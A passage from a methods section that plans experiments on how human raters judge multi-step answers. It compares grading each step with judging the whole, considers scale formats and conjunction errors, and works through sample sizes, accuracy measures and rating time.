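| Steps | The rater grades each step first, or only judges the whole |
| Scale | Percentages, or counts out of 100 answers from a stated reference group |
| Items about the whole | "The final answer is right" alone, "the final answer and every step are right" alone, or both together |

The third factor measures conjunction errors under both joint and separate evaluation. The first factor compares judging the parts with judging the whole of the same answers, a comparison the grading studies lack.

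Suppose that raters who judge only the whole reject 75% of flawed answers, and researchers want a good chance of detecting a rise to 85%. If every judgement came from a different person, they would need about 250 judgements of flawed answers for each version of a factor. But judgements by the same rater tend to be similar, so five judgements from one rater may count as only about three independent ones, and each version would need roughly 90 raters. Assigning 23 people to each of the 12 forms would take 276 people. The 184 who judge the combined item would be enough for all three comparisons, because every rater counts towards all three factors. Showing that two remedies strengthen or weaken each other would take about four times as many people.

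The researchers would have to report sound and flawed answers separately, because any form that makes raters more pessimistic will seem to improve accuracy if half the answers are flawed. In the worked case, a rating of 62% is more accurate than 85% for a flawed answer but less accurate for a sound one. Measured by average squared error, 62% is more accurate overall only if fewer than about 73% of such answers are sound. A useful form widens the gap between the ratings of sound and flawed answers instead of lowering all the ratings.

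The comparison should also account for rating time. If grading the steps takes twice as long as rating the whole answer, the fair comparison is between one step-by-step rating and the average of two whole-answer ratings by different people. The step-by-step form is worth the extra time only if it does better than that average.

Question order and the conflict message matter only for raters who both grade the steps and judge the whole, so testing them requires a second trial. Half the raters would give the overall figure first and half last, and a random group within each half would see the message about their conflicting figures. Researchers could then compare each rater's original figure, revised figure and calculated product with whether the answer was correct.
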